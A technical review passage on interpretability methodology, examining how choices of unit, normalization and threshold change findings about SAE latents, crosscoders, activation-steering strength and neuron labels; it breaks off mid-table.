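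Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used SAE latents to steer two models towards particular emotions and writing styles. The coefficients that worked were between 8 and 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 200 and 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute this gap mainly to decoder conventions. All the Gemma directions they used have length 1, while the lengths of 40 Llama directions range from 0.87 to 2.14.

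The convention can't explain the gap. The steering formula divides each direction by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 adds a vector of length 10 in both models. Even without that division, decoder lengths of up to 2.14 could account for only a factor of about 2, but the coefficients differ by a factor of at least 14. A more plausible cause is that Gemma's activations are longer. Researchers could check this by dividing each coefficient by the typical length of the activations it modifies.

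Decoder length matters when comparing a steering coefficient with the strengths a latent reaches on ordinary text. If a latent's decoder direction has length 2, adding a vector of length 10 along it is equivalent to raising the latent's strength by 5.

### A score that depended on the unit

Units can also affect a finding through the weights in a score. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a small transformer that models the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a health research database. Many of their descriptions are ratios within one latent, so they have no unit. For example, asthma diagnoses account for 94.3% of the total strength of a latent that responds to asthma recorded in spring.

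Antal and colleagues also searched for simple rules that predict when each latent is active, such as "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient has gastritis". They scored the rules with a Matthews correlation that gives stronger activations more weight. In the original version, an active position was weighted in proportion to the latent's raw strength, while an inactive position always had a weight of 1. The unit used to measure the latent's strength therefore determined how much active positions mattered relative to inactive ones.

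Suppose a latent's strengths add up to 100 across its active positions, and a rule covers positions that account for 80 of that total. The rule also wrongly covers 100 of the 9,900 inactive positions. Its score is 0.59. If we multiply the latent's strengths by 10, the score rises to 0.83, although the rule still covers the same positions.

To remove this dependence, Antal and colleagues divided each latent's strengths by its mean strength when active in the training data. Across 7,167 latents, the median score fell from 0.725 to 0.699. The order of the latents barely changed (Spearman rank correlation of 0.985), but the scores of 9.5% of them changed by more than 0.10. Claims about which latents are easiest to describe are therefore fairly safe with either version, but whether a particular latent scores above 0.7 may depend on which version is used.

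The choice of unit had a much larger effect on comparisons between methods. Normalization reduced the median from 0.578 to 0.220 for random directions and from 0.638 to 0.300 for an alternative learned dictionary. With raw weights, SAE latents would have seemed only modestly easier to describe than random directions.

Antal and colleagues had selected their rules using the raw weights, so they checked whether normalization would have changed their choices. For 16.5% of the 7,056 latents with saved candidate rules, none of the rules that scored highest with raw weights still scored highest after normalization. But the new choice improved the normalized score by more than 0.05 for only 1.5% of the latents, which suggests that most of the displaced rules were nearly tied with their replacements.

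### Does a longer activation make a latent stronger?

Changing a latent's unit doesn't change the ratios between its strengths on different tokens, but those ratios still depend on how researchers scale the model's activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all the vectors by one constant, while Gao and colleagues and Antal and colleagues gave every vector the same length. Suppose a latent is equally strong on two tokens after their vectors are set to the same length, and the first token's original vector was twice as long as the second's. In the original units, the latent contributes twice as much to the first token. Whether the latent is equally strong on both tokens therefore depends on whether strength is measured relative to the vector's length or as an absolute amount.

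One argument for using the share is that a transformer's layers normalize the residual stream before reading it, so two vectors that differ only in length look almost identical to them. A standard encoder computes w · x, which is proportional to the length of x as well as to its cosine with w. Naihin and Stambler argue that strengths therefore mix how well an activation matches a latent with how long the activation is. When they swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. (Length still matters a little, because the same addition from a later layer turns a short vector further than a long one.)

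Their cosine-scored SAE replaces w · x with

eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w)

and learns a and b in training. The standard score corresponds to a = 1, and a = 0 ignores length. In Qwen3-8B, training arrived at about 0.26 when all latents shared one value of a, so an activation 16 times as long gets about twice the score instead of 16 times. When each latent had its own value, the mean was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from 0, however, which may have favoured low values.

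Changing how an SAE scores its latents redefines activation strength and can also change which latents the SAE learns. Naihin and Stambler compared cosine-scored and standard SAEs that each had 65,536 latents and reconstructed activations equally well. Across eight classification datasets, the single latent that best predicted each label had an average accuracy of 81% with cosine scoring and 67% with standard scoring. In the standard SAE, 55,789 latents had no counterpart in the cosine-scored one, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

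This is good evidence that many standard latents mostly track length, but it doesn't show that length is always a distraction. The standard SAE was 3.5 percentage points better at detecting sentiment, and cosine scoring lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. A language model that judged the latents' labels rated about a fifth of the latents in each kind of SAE as interpretable.

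### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder, the kind of two-model dictionary mentioned earlier, can compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Each latent has a single strength but two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether the lengths of these directions reveal what chat training added to Gemma 2 2B. The measure they examined is

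Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score equals 1 if a latent's base direction has length zero, 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 0 if its chat direction has length zero. Latents that score 0.9 or above count as "chat-only", meaning the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Those between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared.

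Rescaling a latent doesn't change Δ, because its directions in the two models have to change by the same factor, but rescaling one model's activations does change it. If the chat model's activations were 25% longer, a latent with the same role in both models would have a Δ of 0.6, at the edge of the shared range. Minder and colleagues found that activations were longer in the chat model, which shifted their results towards that model.

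A crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained with an L1 penalty, had 3,176 latents classified as chat-only, but most of these were not specific to the chat model. The penalty caused this error. It multiplies each latent's activation strength by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, which solves the rescaling problem but creates two artefacts.

In *complete shrinkage*, a latent is useful for both models but less useful for the base model. If the penalty on the base direction outweighs the improvement in reconstruction it provides, training shrinks that direction to zero. The missing information then appears in the base model's reconstruction error.

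*Latent decoupling* occurs when a crosscoder uses separate latents to represent something that both models share. A shared latent with strength a and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2a. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength a and one direction of length 1, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. The loss of an ordinary SAE trained on both models' concatenated activations would favor it, because the two directions would form a single vector of length 1.41 and the shared latent's penalty would be only 1.41a.

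Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of activations across each batch of inputs. It doesn't penalize decoder lengths, so training doesn't push them to shrink. It also discourages splitting a shared latent in two, because that would use two of the limited activations instead of one. Their version ranks latents by strength multiplied by the sum of the decoder lengths, so rescaling a latent doesn't affect the ranking. The number of chat-only latents fell to 134, and the number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5.

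To expose the artefacts, they found the multiple of a latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the reconstruction errors instead of the activations detects complete shrinkage. Fitting the reconstructions detects latent decoupling, because other latents have already rebuilt the information in those reconstructions.

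The table shows how many latents had a Δ of at least 0.9 in five pairs of models, and what share of them Minder and colleagues classed as false because a ratio exceeded 0.6.

| What further training added | L1: latents found | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents found | BatchTopK: false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
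| Chat, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medicine, Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The tests need cut-offs of their own. In their main analysis of Gemma, Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio for errors was below 0.2 and its ratio for reconstructions was below 0.5. They also counted how many latents pass at other cut-offs: 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents at 0.2, 979 and 201 at 0.4, 2,035 and 982 at 0.6, and 3,269 and 2,970 at 0.8. More BatchTopK latents than L1 latents pass at all four cut-offs, but the difference shrinks from a factor of 23 to a factor of 1.1.

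Even the direction of this comparison depends on the cut-off for Δ, because most of the BatchTopK latents in these counts have a Δ below 0.9. Among the Gemma latents with a Δ of 0.9 or above, 1,044 from the L1 crosscoder are not classed as false, compared with 133 from BatchTopK. It is therefore much safer to claim that a larger share of BatchTopK's chat-only latents are genuine than to claim that BatchTopK finds more genuine ones.

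A causal experiment supports the safer claim without relying on these cut-offs. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and added the chat contributions of either the higher-Δ half or the lower-Δ half to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's usual ones. With BatchTopK, the higher-Δ half reduced this difference by 50% near the start of a response, and the lower-Δ half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the higher-Δ half did no better than the lower-Δ half. Ranking the L1 latents by the two ratios instead identified an effective half, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents that ranking by Δ did not identify.

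### When two latents are the same feature

The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, so we can't assume that each pair is one feature that the crosscoder split in two.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of similarity. The researchers first remove the arbitrary units by scaling every decoder direction to length 1 and adjusting the strengths so that each latent's contribution stays the same. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two latents' directions. Co-activation is the mean product of their strengths, divided by the square root of the product of their mean squared strengths. It is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their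 strengths are always proportional. For causal similarity, researchers remove each latent's contribution in turn and compare the resulting changes in the model's output.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For instance, two latents could share a decoder direction while one is active only on French novels and the other only on French laws. Their decoder similarity would be 1 and their co-activation 0. Two other latents could always be active together but have perpendicular decoder directions, giving a similarity of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

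Causal similarity depends on both the latents' activity and their directions. If the rest of the network were linear, causal similarity would equal the co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after later layers transform them. With a co-activation of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.5, it would be 0.4. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect if later layers map them to the same change in output. The latents for French novels and French laws would have a causal similarity of 0, even if each changed the output in the same way when active, because they are never active on the same input. In a real network these relationships are only approximate.

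Researchers use different criteria to count how many latents recur across SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung compare only decoder directions. Naihin and Stambler require both a cosine above 0.7 and a correlation of at least 0.7 between activation strengths. Antal and colleagues take a weighted average of six kinds of similarity and count two latents as a strong match if it reaches 0.70. Decoder similarity has a weight of 0.30, so a pair with zero decoder similarity still reaches 0.70 if it matches perfectly on the other five.

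By this criterion, 53.0% of the latents in three SAEs trained on the same transformer had a counterpart in at least one of the other two, but only 29.9% of the groups of matched latents spanned more than one SAE. The first figure is higher because a latent found in all three SAEs counts three times there and only once in the second.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with shares. They weight each latent by its energy, meaning its mean squared strength, and assign one SAE's energy to the other's so that the total penalty is as small as possible. The penalty for assigning energy between two latents is lower the more they co-activate. In two SAEs trained on a small story-writing model, one latent from each had "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about families, the method assigned 98.75% of one latent's energy to the other, where it made up 54.76% of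 the receiving latent's energy. The lower-energy latent is therefore almost completely matched, but the receiving latent also does something else.

The choice of weights affects the result of such a comparison. Across five SAEs trained on the story-writing model, disagreement was greater on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 times its standard error with energy weights, but 1.5 times its standard error when every latent counted equally, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

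## Do conclusions about steering survive a change in the unit of strength?

Papers on steering usually give the strength of an intervention as a single coefficient. If h is the residual stream at some layer and v is a direction, the intervention is

h′ = h + αv

Doubling the steering vector v and halving its coefficient α leaves the steered activation h′ the same, so α can't be interpreted without knowing the length of v. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this within one layer, but not between layers or models, whose activations can have very different lengths. That difference in length is probably why Presa and de Oliveira needed much larger coefficients in Gemma than in Llama.

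### One intervention in four units

Researchers often build a steering vector v by averaging a layer's activations on texts that express a concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. The unit of strength can be the length of this difference, the length of the residual stream vector, or the largest activation that an SAE latent reaches on ordinary text.

Suppose that in model A the residual stream has length 280, the contrast has length 40, and a latent in the direction of v has a maximum strength of 10. In model B, these numbers are 840, 60 and 40. A researcher adds a vector of length 20 in A and then wants to steer B equally strongly. In the table, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, which is also the latent's direction. The latent is inactive before steering.

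| Unit of strength | Vector added | Strength in A | Length of the "equally strong" vector in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw length | αv̂ | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the residual's length | c‖h‖v̂ | 0.07 | 60 |
| Multiple of the contrast | αv | 0.5 | 30 |
| Multiple of the latent's maximum | m · max · v̂ | 2 | 80 |

All four rows describe the same intervention in A, but for B they differ by up to a factor of four. Requiring invariance to scale rules out only raw length as a unit. If we double every activation in A, which the architecture permits, the residual, the contrast and the latent's maximum all double, so the strengths 0.07, 0.5 and 2 still describe the intervention, while the raw length changes from 20 to 40.

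The other units depend on further choices. A contrast is longer if the texts express the concept more strongly, and a latent's observed maximum tends to grow with the size of the sample. The residual's length can be measured separately for each steered token, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), or averaged for the layer, as in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which computes the average from 10,000 web documents.

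Templeton and colleagues used multiples of the maximum, but they set a latent's strength instead of adding to it. If the latent in A were already at 4, setting it to 20 would add a vector of length 16. When they set a latent for coding errors to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. The latent's strength is never negative on any text, so the second setting is outside its normal range in sign as well as size.

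The unit can also determine which layer seems most effective. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along directions for moral concepts, such as care and authority, and measured how quickly the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed. Their two measures of this slope are related by

slope per share of the residual = slope per unit of length × average length of the residual

Suppose one unit of steering vector length changes the score by 0.02 at layer 10, where the residual has length 50, and by 0.01 at layer 30, where the residual has length 200. Steering at layer 10 is then twice as effective per unit of length. But if strength is measured as a fraction of the residual's length, the slopes are 1 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 30, so steering at layer 30 is twice as effective.

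Yu and colleagues use raw length to choose layers, because the share favours deep layers, but they use the share to compare models. Raw length is comparable across the layers of one model, since the skip path carries an added vector forward at its original length. But it favours shallow layers, where the same vector is a larger disturbance.

### A trend with model size

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how such choices can produce a misleading trend. They used 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, to test claims about similarities between language models and brains. For steering, they built a direction for each concept, such as Paris, from a few sentences about it and ten neutral sentences.

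Wu and colleagues first added the unscaled difference of means at a fixed layer and coefficient, then measured the probability that the next token was related to the concept. In the Qwen3 series, the effect rose steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. They built this pipeline to demonstrate the problem, and they point out that the steering literature doesn't claim such a trend. The one systematic comparison across sizes that they cite found that steering became less effective as models grew.

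With a coefficient of 1, the added vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the residual stream, with no clean trend across sizes. Some models therefore received more than twice the relative push of others. Wu and colleagues replaced the pipeline with a four-part protocol:

- Choose directions, neurons, layers and strengths on one part of the data, and score them on another.
- Scale directions to length 1 and express strength as a share of the residual's length.
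- Check that the direction raises the probability of target words relative to control words (Paris against Tokyo), that the control's own direction does the opposite, and that random directions do neither.
- Compare the results with those for shuffled labels or invented concepts, and report confidence intervals.

The table shows the share of concepts that passed these tests under two procedures. The first used a fixed layer and strength. In the second, Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using some concepts and scored the rest. They caution against comparing the two columns point by point because the selection procedures differed. The last column gives the average effect for the second procedure, measured as the change in the log-probability of target words relative to control words.

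| Qwen3 model | Passed, fixed layer and strength | Passed, chosen on other concepts | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With the fixed setting, steering seems to become less reliable in larger models, the opposite of the first result. With held-out selection, the effect is significantly above zero at every model size but has no significant trend across sizes. The slope is 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73).

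This doesn't rule out a moderate rise. The largest of these models is about 4.5 doublings bigger than the smallest, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. It comes from resampling the concepts, so it doesn't reflect how much another model might differ from these five. An ordinary regression on the five models' averages, which treats each model as one observation, gives an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3.

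Wu and colleagues compared four combinations to find out what had caused the apparent rise. They expressed strength either in raw units or as a share of the residual, and they either fixed the layer and strength or chose them on held-out data. All four combinations measured target words against control words instead of using the probability of the next token, and none showed a significant trend. They conclude that the rise appears only when raw units, the next-token measure and a fixed setting are used together.

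The audit is good evidence that the rise was fragile, but weaker evidence that the unit caused it. Even the combination of raw units and a fixed setting had no significant trend, so changing the measure was enough to remove the significance. No combination paired normalized strength with the original measure, so the comparison can't show that correcting the unit alone would have been enough. The raw, fixed combination narrowly missed significance, with a slope of 0.22 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The fully corrected combination had a larger slope, 0.31, but a much wider interval, from −2.87 to 4.05, which Wu and colleagues attribute to using three test prompts per concept instead of six.

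### Other findings in the same audit

Wu and colleagues tested three more findings with similar controls. The most stable was a linear map of the world. In all 17 models, probes on the activations for city names predicted the latitude and longitude of cities they hadn't seen, explaining roughly 43% to 68% of the variance. With shuffled labels, they explained almost none. This stability is unsurprising because a probe involves no steering strength or neuron selection, and any invertible change of basis preserves what it can decode. The result doesn't show that the models use the map.

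Every model also had neurons whose activation varies with the size of a number, but the response shapes found depended on the selection rule. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the numbers 1 to 40 found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls. A neuron that peaks at 18 has a low linear correlation, so this rule would miss such neurons even if they were common. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, they found peaked neurons in every model. Among the 30 best-fitting neurons, the peaked share ranged from 0% in six models to 43% in Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages depend on a cut-off for how much better the curve must fit than a straight line.

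The last finding was about neurons specific to one language. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions, and then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off the Chinese neurons did significantly more damage to Chinese than to English in all 17 models, while switching off the English neurons did significantly more damage to English in only five. They then ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fire for one language than the other, and repeated the test on nine models. The effect was significant in seven of the nine for each language. Wu and colleagues say this reverses the asymmetry, but by this count the asymmetry disappears.

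### Normalization is also a choice

The coefficient that Wu and colleagues call raw multiplies an unscaled difference of means, so it is also a multiple of the contrast. Zhou (2026) deliberately chose the same unit in *FearCaut-Qwen*, which studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Without steering, the model flagged only 27% of the unsafe buildings. Zhou then built a "fear" direction from photographs unrelated to building damage. Adding half a contrast raised the share flagged to 76%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero.

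At the layers Zhou used, the residual stream's average length was between 244 and 391, while the emotion contrasts had lengths between 33 and 59. A coefficient of 1 in residual units would have added a vector about seven times as long as any contrast in the data. Adding even one full contrast reduced the model's balanced accuracy on an emotion recognition test from 61% to 34%.

This is a good reason not to use a coefficient of 1 in residual units, but it isn't an objection to the unit. A researcher could make Zhou's intervention by adding a vector about 0.07 times as long as the residual. Within one layer of one model, converting between the two units only takes multiplication. The danger is reusing coefficients such as 0.5, 1 and 2 in the other unit without converting them.

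The choice of unit can affect conclusions when comparing models. At the extremes of the Qwen3 series, the contrast is 12% of the residual's length in one model and 27% in another, so steering both by the same share of the residual's length applies 2.25 times as many contrasts to the first. The residual's length is a natural unit for measuring how much an intervention disturbs the model's current state, while the contrast is better for comparing the intervention with the difference that the concept makes in ordinary text.

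A steering strength set as a share of the residual does not necessarily have the same effect at every layer and in every model, although its definition is the same and Xenos and colleagues write that it has "the same meaning" in all of them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of SAE latents, scales each coefficient by the residual's length. Between layers 22 and 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters, that length rose from about 75 to about 188, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard. At layer 24 the model lost coherence and the measurements of steerability collapsed. At layer 36 of a model with 9 billion parameters, most latents instead needed coefficients above the range tested. Wu and colleagues concede that their normalization "does not guarantee equal functional dose".

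Scaling steering directions to have the same effect on outputs comes closer to matching their strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared learned directions with random ones, scaled so that both changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. It measured this change with KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, which is unaffected by changes of internal coordinates that preserve the outputs. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answers by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had an average effect close to zero. But the matched strength depends on which unrelated prompts the researcher picks.

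### How the effect changes with strength

A dose-response curve shows the effect of steering at many strengths instead of one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the curve's shape for a simplified language model. The model assumes that each text expresses one concept, each token belongs to one concept, predictions match the training data exactly, and no further layers follow the steered activation.

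Let M(z) be how much more likely token z is after texts with the target concept than after texts without it, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Steering with coefficient α multiplies the original probability p₀(z) by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

p(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p₀ e^(αM) over all tokens)

Suppose we steer towards joy, and the only possible tokens are "joyful", "pleasant" and "table", with M equal to 2, 1 and 0.

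| Coefficient | "joyful" | "pleasant" | "table" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Steering makes "pleasant" more likely at a coefficient of 2, when it takes probability from "table", and less likely at 6, when it loses probability to "joyful". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as the coefficient increases, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens within it. The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

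The cost of steering follows a different law. Near zero, the model's average loss increases by

½Vα²

where V is the average variance of M. Since there is no term proportional to α, halving a small coefficient roughly halves the effect on the concept but cuts the cost to a quarter.

Real transformers normalize the residual stream before making predictions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the coefficient grows without limit, the predictions come to depend only on the steering direction, not the prompt. Their tests on eleven language models largely agreed with the theory. The curves for individual tokens had peaks, and the loss rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. Most concept curves were S-shaped, but some were not where punctuation became the most likely next token.

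Other measures of success rise and then fall as strength increases. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in the difference between target and control words. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a Paris direction at 20% of the residual's length brought the Eiffel Tower into a story, but at 35% the model only repeated words like "Parisian". Their main search over the Qwen3 models used strengths from 25% to 400% of the residual's length. The effects it found are changes in log-probability and may not correspond to usable text.

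Curves can also differ in shape within one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits. Steering for autonomy and deference worked better as strength increased, then suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable kind of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour but did not redirect it at any strength.

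The same study argues that a model's tolerance depends on the direction of the intervention as well as its size. In one example, the model tolerated a coefficient of 3 for autonomy but collapsed at 3 for deference. But the autonomy vector had a length of 10.58 and the deference vector 28.54, so the deference intervention was 2.7 times as large, and size alone could explain the different outcomes.

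### Which statements survive

Multiplying the unit of strength by a positive constant stretches a dose-response curve horizontally and leaves its heights unchanged. A statement like "a coefficient of 10 raises the score by 0.2" therefore depends on the unit, as does any comparison of slopes between models. The sign of the effect at small doses doesn't depend on the unit, even if every model has its own.

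That sign may not be the one researchers intended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector had the reverse effect. The sign at small doses is also weak evidence of the effect at large ones, as "pleasant" shows. Raj steered models in each direction along a vector for hallucination and let them write freely. Average hallucination scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions.

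The best achievable effect also survives a change of unit, because rescaling strength stretches the curve of effect against strength horizontally without changing the height of its peak. It is therefore meaningful to say that model A's best effect is larger than model B's, but not that A responds more to a coefficient of 10. Researchers have to test a wide enough range of coefficients to find the peak. If they try the same few coefficients in every case, the unit determines how much of each curve they see.

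Comparing peaks also works for methods that have no common measure of strength. Xenos and colleagues compared methods that add a vector sized as a share of the residual, one that rotates the activations by an angle, and others that move the activations a fraction of the way to a transformed version. On the personality and emotion benchmarks, they took each method's best score among settings where fluency and relevance to the prompt both exceeded 85%, and then checked other cut-offs.

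A full curve of effect against steering strength contains more information than its initial sign or its peak. Changing the unit of strength shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies pharmacology's distinction between potency, how small a dose is enough, and efficacy, how large the effect can get. It compares chat with agent tasks by estimating the sideways shift between their curves. It argues that a ratio of slopes would depend on the dose and break down where the effect reaches a ceiling. If both curves use the same vector at the same layer of one model, any change of unit shifts them equally, so the distance between them does not depend on the unit.

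These results assume that the new unit is a constant multiple of the old one. Scaling the steering vector in proportion to the length of each token's activation, instead of adding a fixed vector, is a larger change because it pushes long activations harder than short ones. It can alter the height and shape of a curve as well as its position.

Researchers can calculate how much the unit would have to change to reverse a comparison of slopes. Yu and colleagues found a nearly linear response to steering for 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concept, at strengths of up to 20% of the residual's length. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average slope was 0.41 before instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and 1.42 after it. If strength were measured by raw length instead, the order would reverse only if the tuned model's activations were more than about 3.5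 times as long as the base model's. If the tuned model's slope were only 10% larger, activations more than 10% longer would be enough to reverse it.

### Choosing the layer and strength

No coefficient is right for every model, so researchers have to choose one by its results. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that most affects the concept while keeping the loss within a set limit. This gives the same intervention in any unit if the search is fine enough, but researchers still have to decide how much loss to accept.

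Raj tested a procedure of this kind on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The study used one set of examples to choose the layer. Raj then chose the coefficient that had the largest effect on behaviour while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. With all settings then fixed, Raj measured both the effect and the loss on new data.

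The average effect on behaviour was nearly the same on new data (0.124) as on the data used for selection (0.125). The limits on damage held less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of the 24 interventions passed both tests on new data, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. Some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect wide confidence bounds rather than real damage.

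The best layer was 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues, using other concepts and another measure, found that every Qwen3 model did best at about 80%, the deepest of the three positions in their main search. Even when the layer is chosen by results, the choice can still depend on the unit. Raj first scanned all layers with coefficients of 1 and −1, in units of the average contrast at each layer, and then examined only the nine layers around the best one. A different unit could have led Raj to examine different layers.

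The limits also applied only to the three benchmarks Raj had chosen. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not among them, fell by an average of 10 percentage points.

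## How far do a feature's label and score depend on the activation threshold?

Steering a model "towards joy" assumes that the chosen direction represents joy. Such labels are usually based on the inputs that activate a neuron or latent most strongly, so someone has to choose a threshold first. A method from computer vision shows how much this choice can matter.

### Labels from the top 0.5% of activations

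Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, labelled the neurons of image classifiers using a collection of images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Each neuron in these networks produces a map of activations, with one value for each location in the image. Network Dissection finds the value that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the collection and treats those locations as active. It then scores every concept by its overlap with them:

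overlap = (locations that are active and show the concept) / (locations that are active, show the concept, or both)

The concept with the highest overlap becomes the neuron's label. If that overlap is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept.

The first cut-off is a quantile, so rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change which ones pass it, but the label still depends on the quantile researchers choose. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for one layer of a scene classifier. They found fewer objects below 0.5%, while higher settings assigned more neurons to general concepts such as colours and textures. One neuron responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose enough threshold both got the label "brown". They chose 0.5% to reveal fine-grained selectivity.

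An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 10,000 locations, 50 show a horse and 1,000 are brown.

| | Top 0.5% active (50 locations) | Top 4% active (400 locations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active locations that show a horse | 20 | 40 |
| Active locations that are brown | 40 | 200 |
| Overlap with "horse" | 20/80 = 0.25 | 40/410 = 0.10 |
| Overlap with "brown" | 40/1,010 = 0.04 | 200/1,200 = 0.17 |

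Loosening the threshold changes the label from "horse" to "brown", even though the neuron becomes less selective for brown, with the brown share of active locations falling from 80% to 50%. Overlap can be high only when the active area and the concept are similar in size. If 0.5% of all locations are active, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all locations can't reach an overlap of 0.04, even if it is present at every active location.

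Zhou and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off changes how many neurons count as detectors but not how the networks compare. ResNet detected the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but dividing this count by the number of neurons in the layer puts VGG first. The count also depends on the basis. Randomly rotating one layer's activations, which loses no information, reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%.

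### Separate labels for weak and strong activations

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled five ranges of each neuron's activation separately instead of looking for the right threshold. They found the ranges by applying k-means, which groups nearby values, to the neuron's nonzero activations. Rescaling the activations wouldn't change these groups, but taking logarithms first could. Each label could combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or sky".

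The method also labelled neurons in untrained networks, even though those neurons haven't learned any concepts. Their labels were mostly combinations of colours and very general concepts. The table shows how often neurons in a trained ResNet18 received these default labels.

| Range of activations | Average overlap with the label | Neurons with a default label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
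| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
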